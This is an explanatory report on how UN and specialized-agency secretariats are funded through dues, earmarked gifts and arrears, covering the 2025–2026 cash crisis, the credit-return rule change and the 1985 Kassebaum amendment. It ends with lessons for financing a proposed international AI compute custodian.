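# How funding shapes international secretariats, and how an AI compute custodian could be financed

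## How international secretariats are paid for

International organizations such as the United Nations (UN), the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do most of their daily work through a secretariat, a permanent staff of officials who answer to the organization, not to any one government. A secretariat cannot tax, and most of its money comes from member governments, partly as dues they are legally required to pay and partly as gifts. A few states supply much of both. So a secretariat often depends for its salaries on the governments it has to serve, inspect or criticize.

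### Who approves, who pays and who spends

The UN Secretary-General, who heads the Secretariat, proposes a regular budget for each calendar year. Governments then argue over it in the Fifth Committee, the General Assembly's committee for administration and budgets, on which all 193 members sit (Global Issues, *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says*, 2026). The Assembly adopts the result, and the Secretariat works out each member's bill. Members have 30 days to pay, and the Secretariat spends the money.

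The 2026 budget shows how much a proposal can change before the Assembly adopts it. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3.24 billion in a revised proposal, 15% less than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025), a briefing for members of the US Congress. The Fifth Committee negotiated from 6 October to 30 December 2025. That day, the Assembly adopted a budget of $3,450,426,300 without a vote, reports IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The budget was about $210 million more than Guterres had requested but about 7% below the 2025 budget, and it abolished 2,900 staff posts.

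Each member has one vote regardless of how much it pays, and the Assembly settles most budget questions by consensus. It rarely votes on them, but when it does, a decision needs a two-thirds majority, according to the Congressional Research Service, so no single member can vote a budget down. Some American policymakers have long complained that the United States pays the most but has little influence over the result.

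A large payer also decides at home whether to pay. The General Assembly's approval of the budget creates a legal debt, but the United States pays only after Congress has authorized and appropriated the money. A government that loses a budget dispute in the Assembly can therefore reopen it in its own capital, where the other 192 members have no vote.

The UN's regular budget covers its core bodies: the General Assembly, the Security Council and the Secretariat. Peacekeeping has a separate budget, about $5.1 billion for the year to June 2027, and the five permanent members of the Security Council pay a higher percentage of it than of the regular budget, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?* The UN's 15 specialized agencies, including WHO, have their own governing bodies, approve their own budgets and bill their members directly.

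### How the scale of assessments works

Dues are formally called assessed contributions. Each member owes a fixed percentage of the approved budget, listed in a table called the scale of assessments. A technical body, the Committee on Contributions, prepares the scale, and the UN General Assembly adopts it every three years. The current scale, in the Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), runs from 2025 to 2027 and follows the principle that members should contribute broadly according to their capacity to pay.

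The calculation starts from gross national income, the total income of a country's residents and businesses. The committee averages it over the past three and six years, so that one bad year does not swing the result, and normally converts it to dollars at market exchange rates. It then takes off an allowance for foreign debt. Next comes a discount for poorer countries, meaning those whose income per head falls below the average for all members. The discount is 80% of the gap, measured as a share of the average:

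counted income = national income × [1 − 0.8 × (average income per head − own income per head) ÷ average income per head]

A country with half the average income per head has a gap of 50%. Its discount is 80% of that gap, or 40%, so the calculation counts 60% of its national income. A country with a tenth of the average has a gap of 90% and a discount of 72%, so only 28% of its income counts. India has a larger economy than Canada, but because of this discount its rate is less than half of Canada's (1.106% against 2.543%).

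Each country's rate starts as its share of all counted income and is then adjusted to fit within limits. Every member pays at least 0.001%. The least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest states, pay at most 0.01% each. The maximum for any member is 22%, which only the United States reaches; in the UN's early years, the American rate was close to 40%. The rates must add up to 100%, so when a discount or ceiling lowers one member's rate, other members' rates rise.

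A member's bill is its rate multiplied by the budget. For 2026, the United States' bill is 22% of $3,450,426,300, or about $759 million, and China's is 20.004%, or about $690 million.

| Member | Rate, 2025–2027 | Share of the 2026 regular budget |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | $759.1 million |
| China | 20.004% | $690.2 million |
| Japan | 6.930% | $239.1 million |
| Germany | 5.692% | $196.4 million |
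| United Kingdom | 3.991% | $137.7 million |
| India | 1.106% | $38.2 million |
| Bangladesh | 0.010% | $345,000 |
| Tuvalu | 0.001% | $34,500 |

Members' actual bills differ a little from these figures because of tax. The UN levies an internal tax on its employees' salaries and credits the proceeds to members in proportion to their rates. The United States also taxes its own citizens on the UN payroll, so the UN refunds those employees and deducts the refunds from the American credit. The United Nations assessment document for 2025 lists $330.8 million in tax and $72.8 million in refunds. The refunds equalled the American share of the tax, 22%, so the United States had no credit left. The credit lowers other members' bills. Poland's rate gives a 2026 bill of $28.7 million, but the net figure in the UN Committee on Contributions' *Contributions received for 2026 for the United Nations Regular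 Budget* (2026) is $26.5 million. The United States owes slightly more than $760 million.

Two members thus owe 42% of the regular budget, and the top five owe almost 59%. More than two dozen members pay the minimum rate and together owe less than $1 million. Even the largest bills are small for a large government. Human Rights Watch (2026) compares the entire $3.45 billion budget with the US State Department's budget of $50.7 billion for the 2026 fiscal year. The American share would be about 1.5% of the State Department's budget, so the United States can afford to pay even when it does not.

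Several specialized agencies use the UN's scale with small adjustments for their different memberships. *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), again lists the American rate as 22.000%, and China's as 20.006%. Many secretariats therefore depend on the same few governments, and a policy change in one capital can affect them all. By the end of August 2026, the United States had paid the FAO none of that year's dues.

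### Gifts, and the strings on them

Voluntary contributions are payments that a government, foundation or other donor chooses to make. They can be core money, which the organization's governing body decides how to use, or earmarked money, which the donor assigns to a particular purpose, place or project. A government could give a children's agency $10 million to spend as its board thinks best, or $10 million for vaccinations in one country. The agency would record the same income either way, but its board could move the money to a worse outbreak elsewhere only in the first case.

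The UN System Chief Executives Board (2024), which brings together the heads of the UN's organizations, sorts their income into assessed contributions, voluntary core contributions, voluntary earmarked contributions and revenue from other activities, such as charges for services. The latest figures, for 2024, cover the whole family of UN organizations, and Tamonan (2026), in *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations*, puts the total at $68.3 billion:

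| Type of income | Amount, 2024 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Earmarked gifts | $41.4 billion | 61% |
| Assessed contributions | $13.8 billion | 20% |
| Core gifts | $5.3 billion | 8% |
| Other activities | $5.3 billion | 8% |

The listed parts add up to about $2.5 billion less than the total. Tamonan does not explain the gap, but it is too small to change the overall pattern. Dues make up a fifth of the UN system's income, and roughly eight of every nine dollars in voluntary contributions are earmarked. An earlier and narrower count gave a similar result. The United Nations (2025) found that core money, which is not earmarked, made up 12.7% of voluntary contributions for development and humanitarian work in 2023. In 2010, the earmarked share of all UN income was closer to half.

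These averages combine two quite different kinds of organization. The UN itself and the specialized agencies receive dues, although many of them, even the UN Secretariat, also collect large gifts. Germany's share of the regular budget is about $200 million a year, but it provided the Secretariat with $750.6 million in 2024, so most of that money must have come from something other than regular dues.

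The UN Children's Fund (UNICEF) and the World Food Programme (WFP), which delivers food aid, have no dues and rely on voluntary contributions from governments and other donors. Both are bigger than the Secretariat, with WFP taking in $10.4 billion in 2024 and UNICEF $8.6 billion. Gifts can therefore pay for work on a scale that members have never agreed to fund through dues. But no formula spreads the cost, and no ceiling limits how much an organization can rely on one donor. The United States provided $4.4 billion of WFP's income, or 42%, nearly double the largest share that the UN's scale of dues allows. The American share at UNICEF was about 13%, so a gift-funded body doesn't have to rely this heavily on one government.

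Gifts also change which states count as large funders. In 2024 the United States paid the UN system $14.3 billion in dues and gifts, about 21% of its total income. (The 30.6% that Tamonan reports fits voluntary income alone.) Germany followed with $4.8 billion and the United Kingdom with $3.1 billion. China, which owes a fifth of the regular budget, came fourth among governments with $2.4 billion, less than 4% of the system's income. Relying on gifts rather than dues has therefore made secretariats less dependent on China and more dependent on a few European governments, with the United States a major funder in both cases.

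Those figures predate the cuts of 2025. According to MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses multilateral organizations, some UN organizations lost up to half of their funding that year, mostly because American and European donors gave less. Donors can stop giving without breaking any rule, but members are obliged to pay their dues and still owe whatever they don't pay. The Charter's penalty for not paying is mild. A member may lose its vote in the General Assembly once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two years.

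### Starving and steering

A funder can harm a secretariat's independence in two ways. It can starve the secretariat of the money it needs to do its job, by paying late, withholding dues or withdrawing from the organization. It can also steer the secretariat by using money to change how the job is done, usually by paying only for the parts it wants.

The UN's cash shortage is a case of starving. In spring 2026 the United States owed the regular budget $2.04 billion, according to United Nations figures, which is more than half of a full year's spending. Guterres had already warned members in January of "imminent financial collapse" (Hendra, *Cut to the Quick*, 2026). By the end of September the debt had fallen to $1.31 billion, according to congressional figures in Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). A member can starve an office without hostile intent.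 The United States pays late partly because its fiscal year does not match the UN's, but an office that cannot meet its payroll is in the same trouble whatever the reason.

A funder can also steer an organization by choosing which of its work to pay for. While its UN dues went unpaid, the Trump administration pledged $2 billion for humanitarian relief through the UN in 2026, as Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes* describes. Washington chose what the $2 billion would buy, whereas the dues would have gone to a programme that all 193 members had approved, including parts that Washington dislikes. With enough choices of this kind, a funder can reshape an organization without winning a vote in it. A member can also combine steering with starving by withholding its dues until the organization changes a policy.

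Both dangers would face a compute custodian, a proposed international body whose approval companies and governments would need before using very large amounts of AI computing power. That power comes from specialized chips, housed in data centres, on which developers train and run AI models. The custodian's staff would examine applications, check that they were truthful, and approve or refuse them. Whoever controls the custodian's money may gain control of its approvals. A government that wanted a permit for its own industry could withhold its dues while the decision was pending, or offer to pay for inspections only in other countries. If dues followed the UN's scale, 42% of the budget would come from the United States and China, where many of the applicants would probably also be based. The damage from a funding cut might also be hard to see. When a food agency loses a tenth of its income,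 fewer people eat and somebody reports it, but the custodian could still decide every application on time while checking each one less carefully.

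## Unpaid dues and the UN cash shortage

UN members owe their dues under a treaty, but nobody can make them pay. The UN cannot sue a government before the International Court of Justice, because only states can be parties to its cases. It charges no interest on late dues and cannot seize a government's property. The General Assembly could in theory expel a member that persistently breaks the UN Charter, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where five members have a veto. The remaining penalty is the loss of a member's vote in the Assembly, but when two great powers were about to lose their votes in 1964, the other members found a way to avoid applying it.

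### The duty to pay and the penalty for not paying

Article 17 of the Charter requires members to pay "the expenses of the Organization" in shares set by the General Assembly. A government that voted against a programme still owes its share of the cost.

Two governments soon disputed what counts as an expense. The Assembly sent a force to Egypt after the Suez crisis of 1956, and in 1960 the UN sent a much larger one to the Congo. The Assembly divided the cost of both among all members. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either force, and France refused to pay for the one in the Congo. The Soviet Union argued that the Charter leaves the use of troops to the Security Council, where it had a veto. If the Assembly could charge members for troops, a majority could use the budget to bypass that veto.

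In December 1961 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for its opinion. In July 1962, in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*, the judges found by nine votes to five that members owed the money. They reasoned that Article 17 covers spending that serves one of the UN's purposes, not only administrative costs such as salaries and buildings, and that keeping the peace is the first purpose in the Charter. The Charter gives the Security Council "primary" responsibility for peace, which the judges took to mean that the Assembly has some responsibility too. Only the Council can order enforcement action against a state, but the judges did not regard either force as enforcement. The Court's advisory opinions are not binding. The Assembly voted to accept this one in December 1962, but the Soviet Union and France continued to refuse to pay.

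That made Article 19 relevant. Under this rule, a member loses its Assembly vote once its debt reaches two full years' dues. The Assembly can waive the penalty if the member could not pay for reasons beyond its control, and it has done so repeatedly for very poor states such as Somalia and the Comoros. The penalty applies only in the Assembly, so a permanent member of the Security Council keeps its veto however much it owes.

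By the time the Assembly met on 1 December 1964, the Soviet Union was over the two-year limit, and France would cross it on 1 January. The United States held that the loss of the vote was automatic, since Article 19 provides that such a member "shall have no vote". The Soviet Union replied that only a two-thirds majority could take a member's vote away, and hinted that it might leave the UN. Most other members wanted neither to drive the Soviet Union out nor to give up Article 19, so they avoided votes. Throughout the session the Assembly dealt only with business that nobody objected to, and delegates settled Security Council elections in private consultations. Albania forced one procedural vote in February 1965. The United States did not object, arguing that a vote on procedure did not affect its position on Article 19.

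In August 1965 the American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, told members that the United States would no longer press for the penalty, since the Assembly was plainly unwilling to apply it. He added that if other members could make exceptions to the rule of shared payment, the United States reserved the option to do the same. Normal voting resumed in September. The Court had settled the legal question three years earlier, but the debtors still escaped the penalty because the other members needed them to take part. Goldberg's reservation also gave later American governments a precedent for withholding dues.

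Since then the penalty has mostly fallen on poor states and states under sanctions. Venezuela had lost its vote by January 2026, when it owed $38 million, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The United States owed the regular budget almost 60 times as much and kept its vote, because the debt limit in Article 19 depends on each member's own dues.

A debtor can also stay just under the limit. Suppose a member owes $10 million a year and pays nothing for two years. When the Secretariat counts arrears on 1 January of the third year, the member owes $20 million and loses its vote. If it had paid even one dollar, it would have kept its vote. From then on it would have to pay about $10 million a year to stay under the limit, but it would never have to clear the old debt. Article 19 therefore allows each member an interest-free loan of almost two years' dues.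 In 2021 Iran, which had lost its vote while American sanctions blocked its bank transfers, regained it by paying only the minimum, about $16 million, from funds frozen in South Korea.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026), the United States was in danger of losing its vote in the late 1990s, until Congress agreed to pay part of its overdue UN dues in exchange for reforms.

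### From late payment to undelivered work

A budget of $3.45 billion comes to about $288 million a month, much of it for salaries. The bills go out around the turn of the year, and if every member paid on time, the Secretariat would have most of the year's money by February. India pays in February, but only 119 of the 193 members had paid their dues by early July 2026, according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026).

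The Secretariat first draws on reserves to cover the gap. The main reserve, the Working Capital Fund, holds $250 million when full, less than one month's spending. The finance office can then draw on a second reserve, the Special Account, and borrow cash left over from closed peacekeeping missions. The Secretariat must repay this money when the dues arrive. Reserves can therefore cover a shortage caused by a late payment, but they only postpone the shortage if the payment never comes.

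When the reserves run low, the Secretariat cuts spending, usually starting with a hiring freeze. A freeze saves money quickly without dismissing anyone, but it shrinks whichever offices staff happen to leave, whether or not the work there matters. By May 2025 the UN had frozen hiring, cut spending and scaled back some services, according to Global Issues' *UN faces deepening financial crisis, urges members to pay up* (2025). Members then owed $2.4 billion to the regular budget and $2.7 billion to peacekeeping.

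The Secretariat can also delay its own payments. In July 2026 the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, expected to have no cash left for September, when heads of government come to New York for the Assembly's annual meeting. He planned to keep the meeting going by "scrounging around and stopping other payments". In peacekeeping, some of the late payments are reimbursements to governments for the troops and equipment they supply. These governments, many of them poor, are in effect lending the UN money on behalf of members that have not paid.

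Because of the cash shortage, the UN does less than its members approved. Guterres told the Fifth Committee in October 2025 that 10% of the 2024 budget had gone unspent for lack of funds and that the figure for 2025 could reach 20%, the United Nations reported. The Assembly had argued over the programme line by line, but which parts went ahead then depended on the cash available, and nobody had voted for the resulting cuts.

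A member can do some of this damage even if it eventually pays in full. China owed nothing from earlier years in January 2026, but it pays late. It still owed $381 million at the end of September 2024 and $192 million at the end of September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). In early July 2026 it owed about $430 million. The UN's spokesman announced in early September that China had paid its regular dues in full, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026). The bill was more than $641 million, which would cover more than two months of the UN's spending, and part of it was paid about seven months late. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026), blames the cash shortage mostly on American withholding and very late Chinese payment.

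China's late payments are a less serious problem than American non-payment, because China's money arrives within the year and most of it still gets spent, whereas American money may not arrive at all. But if a large payment comes in November or December, the Secretariat doesn't have time to recruit people and run programmes before the year ends, so some of the money goes unspent. Until 2026, the UN had to give back all unspent money, even money it had never received.

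### How the UN refunded money it never had

If the Secretariat spends less than its approved budget in a budget period, it credits the difference against members' next bills, divided according to the scale of assessments. The rule is about 75 years old, and it makes sense if everyone pays. Unspent money is then a real saving that belongs to the members, and returning it stops the Secretariat from quietly building up a fund of its own.

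The rule works badly when a large member does not pay. If the budget is 100 and a member that owes 22 pays nothing, the other members pay 78 and the Secretariat spends 78. Because it has spent 22 less than the budget, the Secretariat has to credit members with 22, although it never received that money. The members that paid get 78% of the credit, or 17.2, off their next bills. The remaining 4.8 reduces the debt of the member that paid nothing.

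In the second year the budget is again 100. The paying members would owe 78, but after the credit they pay only 60.8. The Secretariat spends 60.8, which leaves 39.2 "unspent", and the next credit is even larger:

| Year | Dues of the paying members | Credit from the year before | Cash the UN collects and spends | "Unspent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 0 | 78.0 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 78 | 17.2 | 60.8 | 39.2 |
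| 3 | 78 | 30.5 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| 4 | 78 | 41.0 | 37.0 | 63.0 |

Each year's cash is 78% of the previous year's:

next year's cash = 78 − 0.78 × (100 − this year's cash) = 0.78 × this year's cash

If one member refused to pay its 22% of the budget, the UN's cash would thus fall by almost two-thirds in four years, even if every other member paid in full. The real decline was slower because the United States made some payments in most years, the UN had reserves, and the UN deducted each year's credits from members' bills about two years later, after the accounts had closed. Even so, Camelli's *How the Revised UN Credit-Return Methodology Works* reports that the UN's Board of Auditors called the process a "potentially dangerous spiral". Guterres called it "a race to bankruptcy".

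By mid-2026, the sums the UN was due to return had become too large for it to survive. According to Ramanathan in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), without a change the UN would have had to return about $225 million of peacekeeping money in July 2026, $420 million of the regular budget in January 2027 and another $900 million of peacekeeping money in July 2027, for a total of about $1.5 billion.

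The Assembly changed the rule on 30 June 2026. Under the UN General Assembly's *Credit-return methodology* (2026), the Secretariat still calculates the whole credit but automatically returns only three parts of it: money it had set aside in earlier years and no longer needs, income above the forecast, and unspent dues that members paid for that year. The rest exists only because some members did not pay. The Secretariat records it in a separate account for each member that has not paid in full and holds it until the missing dues arrive.

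In the example, the UN would collect 78 in the first year. If it spent 75, the unspent part of the budget would be 25. The UN would return to members only the 3 it actually has, not the other 22, which it never received. One member's refusal to pay would no longer shrink the UN's cash year after year, but it would still leave the UN 22 short every year.

The change cut the amount due back over the following 12 months from $1.5 billion to about $320 million, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis*. Ramanathan compared the UN to a sinking boat and told members they had plugged enough of the holes for it to reach the shore, where they could begin to repair it.

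Guterres had been asking for relief from the rule for some time. One reason for the delay is probably that members who pay on time also stood to lose the credits, which lowered their bills. In October 2025 the European Union's representative insisted that no cash measure should put an extra burden on members that always meet their obligations. The members settled on a four-year trial, which began with the peacekeeping bills of July 2026 (Xinhua gives July 2027, which conflicts with the resolution). The Assembly is to decide on the trial's future during the session that opens in September 2028.

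Russia obtained a provision for members that want to pay but cannot because sanctions block their transfers. The Secretariat must list these cases separately from those of members that choose not to pay.

The new rule also does little about payments that arrive late but within the year. If a member pays 20 in December and the Secretariat cannot spend it by the 31st, the money counts as dues received but unspent, and it goes back to members. For this calculation, the Secretariat applies any payment first to the current year's bill, even if the payer is years behind. The United States paid about $885 million to the regular budget in 2026, more than its $767 million bill for the year, so it counts as having paid for 2026. If the Secretariat holds back spending in the spring because it has no cash, and then has money left at the end of the year as a result, members could get that money back as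 a normal saving.

### The crisis of 2025 and 2026

The United States had paid late for decades before it stopped paying. According to the Congressional Research Service, it pays some of its dues up to a year late, a practice that dates from President Reagan's withholdings in the 1980s. Congress has also capped American payments at 25% of the peacekeeping budget since the 1990s, although the UN now assesses the American share at 26.15%. Congress often waived the cap until 2017. Human Rights Watch estimates that the cap alone had produced more than a billion dollars of arrears before 2025.

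In 2025 the second Trump administration stopped paying its UN dues, and Congress cancelled some of the money it had already approved for UN bodies. By 30 September the United States owed the regular budget $1.495 billion, about 50% more than a year earlier and 80% of the total members owed. Peacekeeping was hit harder. From July to September 2025, members paid $1.44 billion in peacekeeping dues, down from $2.6–2.8 billion in the same months of each of the previous four years. In October a UN official announced that about a quarter of all peacekeepers, 13,000 to 14,000 soldiers and police, would have to go home, as Daily Sabah's *UN to slash peacekeeping forces by 25% amid budget pressures* reported. Members later approved a peacekeeping budget for 2026–27 that was 10% smaller than the previous one.

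The Secretariat also cut its permanent staff. Global Issues reported that by October 2026 Guterres put the number of posts cut at 3,116, slightly more than the 2026 budget had abolished. Far fewer people lost their jobs, because the UN had planned for the cuts a year and a half ahead, with voluntary departures and reassignments, and because a hiring freeze leaves many posts empty before they are abolished. In September the Congressional Research Service reported that just over 1,000 staff departures were still being arranged.

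These cuts could not have ended the cash shortage, because a smaller budget also lowers the dues of the members that pay. In the earlier example, members pay 78 of a budget of 100 and leave 22 unpaid. A 7% cut, the size members made for 2026, lowers the paid dues to 72.5 and the unpaid dues to 20.5. The gap shrinks by 1.5, but the UN has 5.5 less to spend. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary published by Foreign Policy in Focus, also argues that the cuts address spending but not income. The cuts did help by letting the Secretariat choose which work to stop, rather than losing whatever work depended on jobs that happened to fall vacant.

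Guterres warned of financial collapse in a letter to ambassadors dated 28 January 2026. He blamed unpaid dues and the credit rule, and predicted that things would soon get worse, according to CTV News' *Guterres warns of UN's imminent financial collapse*. Three weeks later the United States paid about $160 million toward the regular budget, as Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes* (2026) reported. That covered a little over two weeks of spending.

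The new credit rule at the end of June spared the UN from returning money but did not bring in any dues. On 1 July Ramanathan still expected the regular budget to run out of cash by the end of August. Two payments kept the UN running. China settled its bill by early September, and the same month the United States paid $827 million, of which $725 million went to the regular budget and $102 million to peacekeeping, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). Together, the $725 million and the $430 million that China had owed in July could cover about four months of spending at the budgeted rate, roughly the rest of the year. In April the United States had reportedly offered to pay a large part of its debt in return for reforms.

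So the UN's ability to pay its staff in the autumn of 2026 depended on two governments, and it made little difference whether the other members paid on time. Both governments paid, but the Secretariat could not know in July that they would, so it had to hold back spending that the Assembly had already approved in case they didn't.

The American payments of 2026 came to almost $1 billion, yet the total debt was higher in September than at the start of the year:

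| Date | Owed to the regular budget | Owed to peacekeeping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February 2026 | $2.20 billion | $1.8 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 30 April 2026 | $2.04 billion | $2.25 billion | $4.28 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $1.31 billion | $2.95 billion | $4.26 billion |

The payments helped the regular budget, but the peacekeeping debt grew by more than a billion dollars as the UN issued new bills. In August, before the September payment, the UN put the total American debt at more than $5 billion, according to L'Orient Today's *Guterres says he expects budget contribution from US very soon*. The United States does not accept the full figure.

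India told the Fifth Committee in October that members' unpaid dues to the regular budget had fallen to $1.46 billion, from $1.87 billion a year earlier, and that one member owed more than 90% of the arrears. Guterres has proposed a 2027 budget 1.2% below the approved level for 2026. He warned members that efficiency could not make up for unstable finances.

The next count under Article 19 falls on 1 January 2027, and the United States is close to the limit of two years' dues, at which a member loses its vote. Its share of the regular budgets for 2025 and 2026 is about $1.6 billion, and its share of the last two peacekeeping budgets, $5.4 billion and $5.1 billion, is about $2.7 billion. Its limit is therefore roughly $4.3 billion. At the end of September it owed $4.26 billion, and without its September payment it would have owed about $5.1 billion. Whether or not the US government had Article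 19 in mind, the payment brought the debt down to about the limit. This estimate is too rough to show whether the United States will keep its vote. The Secretariat uses the exact bills and due dates, and a new peacekeeping bill or another American payment before the end of December could change the result.

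## Withholding to win concessions: the Kassebaum amendment and its successors

In August 1985 the US Congress passed the Kassebaum-Solomon amendment, named after Senator Nancy Kassebaum and Representative Gerald Solomon. It would cut American dues to the UN by a fifth until the UN gave its largest payers more votes on the budget. In December 1986 the UN changed how it decides its budget, though not in the way the law required, and the American debt to the regular budget kept growing for another three years. Later attempts to trade dues for reforms followed the amendment's model.

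### What the amendment required

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, most large contributors voted against the UN budget or abstained, but it passed anyway, according to Bite (1995), *U.N. Regular Budget Funding*, a report for Congress. *The Legal Case for Cutting U.S. Funding for the United Nations* (1986), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, reported that 15 of the 159 members paid close to 80% of the budget, while 80 members, a majority, together paid less than 1%. Annual spending somewhat more than tripled in ten years. The paper gives the increase as more than 700%, from about $220 million to $1.5 billion, but it seems to compare one year's spending with two years' (the budget for 1984 and 1985 together was $1.6 billion).

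From fiscal year 1987, the amendment barred the United States from paying more than 20% of the annual budget of the UN or any specialized agency, unless the organization gave members votes on budget matters in proportion to their contributions. The United States then owed 25% of the UN's budget, so the cap would cut its payment by a fifth and the UN's income by 5%. *Implications of Reductions in U.S. Funding* (1986), a study by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, lists a reduction of $42.1 million from an American bill of $210.3 million. Six specialized agencies stood to lose another $37 million. Agencies in which the American share was below 20% would lose nothing.

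The UN could hardly have met the condition as written. Weighted voting would have required amending the Charter, and State Department officials told GAO there was little chance of that. They avoided saying what smaller change would be enough, because they did not want a polarizing debate. In June 1986 a Justice Department official, Allan Gerson, said publicly that the wording left "a lot to be negotiated". Even under weighted voting, the United States would have had only a quarter of the votes and would have needed allies to block a budget, which required a two-thirds majority to pass.

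### Separating the amendment from the deficit cuts

The UN was also losing American money because Congress was trying to reduce the federal deficit. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act required automatic cuts across most government programmes, including a 4.3% cut in funding for dues to international organizations in fiscal 1986.

The State Department spread this cut unevenly. It planned to cut 2.15% from several agencies it considered responsive to American interests, including the IAEA, but 4.3% from WHO and 7.11% from the UN. WHO's director-general complained that Washington had singled out his agency "wrongly and unfairly". The cuts totaled only about $18 million across eight organizations, but officials had used a general saving to reward some secretariats and punish others.

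By December 1986 the United States had withheld $110 million of its $210 million UN bill. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials Cheer Adoption of Fiscal Reform by United Nations* attributed most of this to the Kassebaum amendment. But the Christian Science Monitor's *UN reform vote improves prospect of restored US funding* attributed about $42 million to the amendment, which matches GAO's figure and is less than two-fifths of the amount withheld.

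Over a longer period the amendment's share was smaller still. GAO's *Issues Related to Payment of U.S. Contributions* (1989) sorted what the United States had withheld from the UN and seven agencies by the end of fiscal 1989:

| Reason for withholding | Amount |
|---|---|
| Congress appropriated less than the United States owed | about $300 million |
| Kassebaum amendment | $79 million |
| Dispute over refunds of American staff's taxes | about $38 million |
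| Objections to particular UN activities | about $16 million |
| Two other laws seeking reforms | $7.8 million |
| Total | about $440 million |

The $300 million includes the Gramm-Rudman cut and a much larger shortfall in fiscal 1989. In late 1987 the White House and Congress agreed on spending limits to avoid another round of automatic cuts. The dollar then fell, which raised what the United States owed most agencies. The spending limits left its dues about $140 million short, which no UN reform could have prevented. The eight organizations also reported exchange-rate losses of about $292 million at the end of 1987, and other members owed them $194 million.

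So the amendment caused a fairly small part of the cash crisis. That part mattered more than its size suggests because it was the one the UN could hope to reverse by making changes.

### What the UN changed

In December 1985 the General Assembly adopted Japan's proposal to create a group of 18 experts to review the UN's administration and finances. In April 1986, six months before the American cap took effect, Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar froze hiring. He found $60 million in cuts to help close a $76 million deficit, according to a May 1986 Los Angeles Times editorial, *Funding the U.N*. In August the experts recommended cutting the staff by 15%, with deeper cuts at the top.

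The Assembly adopted most of their recommendations on 19 December 1986 in resolution 41/213, without a vote. The resolution, reprinted in ECLAC's *Selected Resolutions Concerning the Review of the Efficiency* (1987), also changed the budget process. In the year before each two-year budget, the Secretary-General submits an outline with the main priorities, the estimated total cost and the growth over the previous budget. The 21-member Committee for Programme and Coordination reviews the outline, and the Assembly decides on it before the Secretary-General drafts the full budget. A contingency fund limits later additions. If new programmes cost more than the fund holds, the UN must take the money from low-priority work or postpone the new programmes.

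Large payers thus gained an early say on the total, but no extra votes. Under the resolution, the Committee for Programme and Coordination would "continue its existing practice" of deciding by consensus, so it acts only when no member objects. The Fifth Committee would seek the "broadest possible agreement" before sending the outline to the Assembly. The UN's legal counsel advised that none of this affected the Charter's voting rules, and the Assembly agreed.

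The American ambassador, Vernon Walters, called the arrangement a "two-way veto". It gave the United States more power to block decisions than weighted voting would have, since a single objection can hold up a consensus. But every other member gained the same power, and the arrangement was not binding. Pilon (1987), in *Assessing the United Nations' 41st General Assembly*, another Heritage paper, predicted that the consensus would break down and the majority would then outvote the United States as before.

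That took almost 20 years. From 1988 the Assembly passed its budgets without a dissenting vote, and large contributors used the threat of dissent to hold spending down. In 1993 Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali asked for a budget of $2.749 billion, with 1% growth above inflation. The United States and most other large contributors refused to consider it, and members settled on $2.58 billion. The Clinton administration then withheld 20% of the next American payment until it saw how the 1996–97 budget was developing. The proposal for that budget was smaller in real terms.

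The consensus broke in 2006. The United States had led a campaign to limit spending from the two-year budget to $950 million, about six months' worth, until members approved management reforms. The G-77, a bloc of developing countries, forced a vote on the reforms in April and won by 108 to 50. In June the Assembly lifted the spending limit anyway. In December 2007 it adopted the next budget by 142 votes to 1, with only the United States voting against, according to *Congress Should Withhold Funding for Spendthrift U.N.* (Schaefer 2008).

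Schaefer, who favours withholding, calls the amendment a "modest success". He also points out that consensus hinders reformers, because a member that can block new spending can also block the closing of an old programme, so useless work continues as long as one government wants it.

The savings of the 1980s were less substantial than the changes in budget procedure. The eight organizations that GAO studied reported cutting about $220 million of spending in 1986 and 1987, largely by leaving posts vacant and postponing meetings, travel and purchases rather than by reorganizing. They also drew about $350 million from reserves, which members would normally have to refill later, partly through additional dues. GAO concluded that the financial crisis had "helped to stimulate" budget reform, but doubted that the new procedures would slow spending in the long run.

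### Whether full payment resumed

After the December 1986 vote, Walters and another American official, Alan Keyes, said the administration would ask Congress for all of the withheld $110 million. But the United States' debt to the regular budget grew from $147 million at the end of 1986 to $365 million at the end of 1989, when it accounted for 79% of everything members owed.

The conditions had also grown by September 1988, when President Reagan released $44 million. To do so, he had to certify progress on consensus budgeting, staff cuts and limits on secondment (governments lending their own officials to the Secretariat), according to the Reagan Library (1988). Congress was mainly worried about seconded Soviet officials, many of whom it believed were spies. Most of the specialized agencies had by then adopted some form of consensus budgeting, which the President accepted as meeting the original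 demand.

Reagan promised full funding in his next budget, and his successor, George H. W. Bush, began paying off the old debt in instalments. Congress repealed the amendment in 1991. But it stopped appropriating money for the old debt in fiscal 1994, and at the end of that year the United States still owed $248 million. A 1994 law allowed the President to withhold 20% if consensus budgeting lapsed, but only from dues that the law itself authorized, as the text in the U.S. Code's *Authorization of appropriations; payment of expenses* (2009) shows. When the Assembly outvoted the United States in 2007, Schaefer had to ask Congress for a new withholding law.

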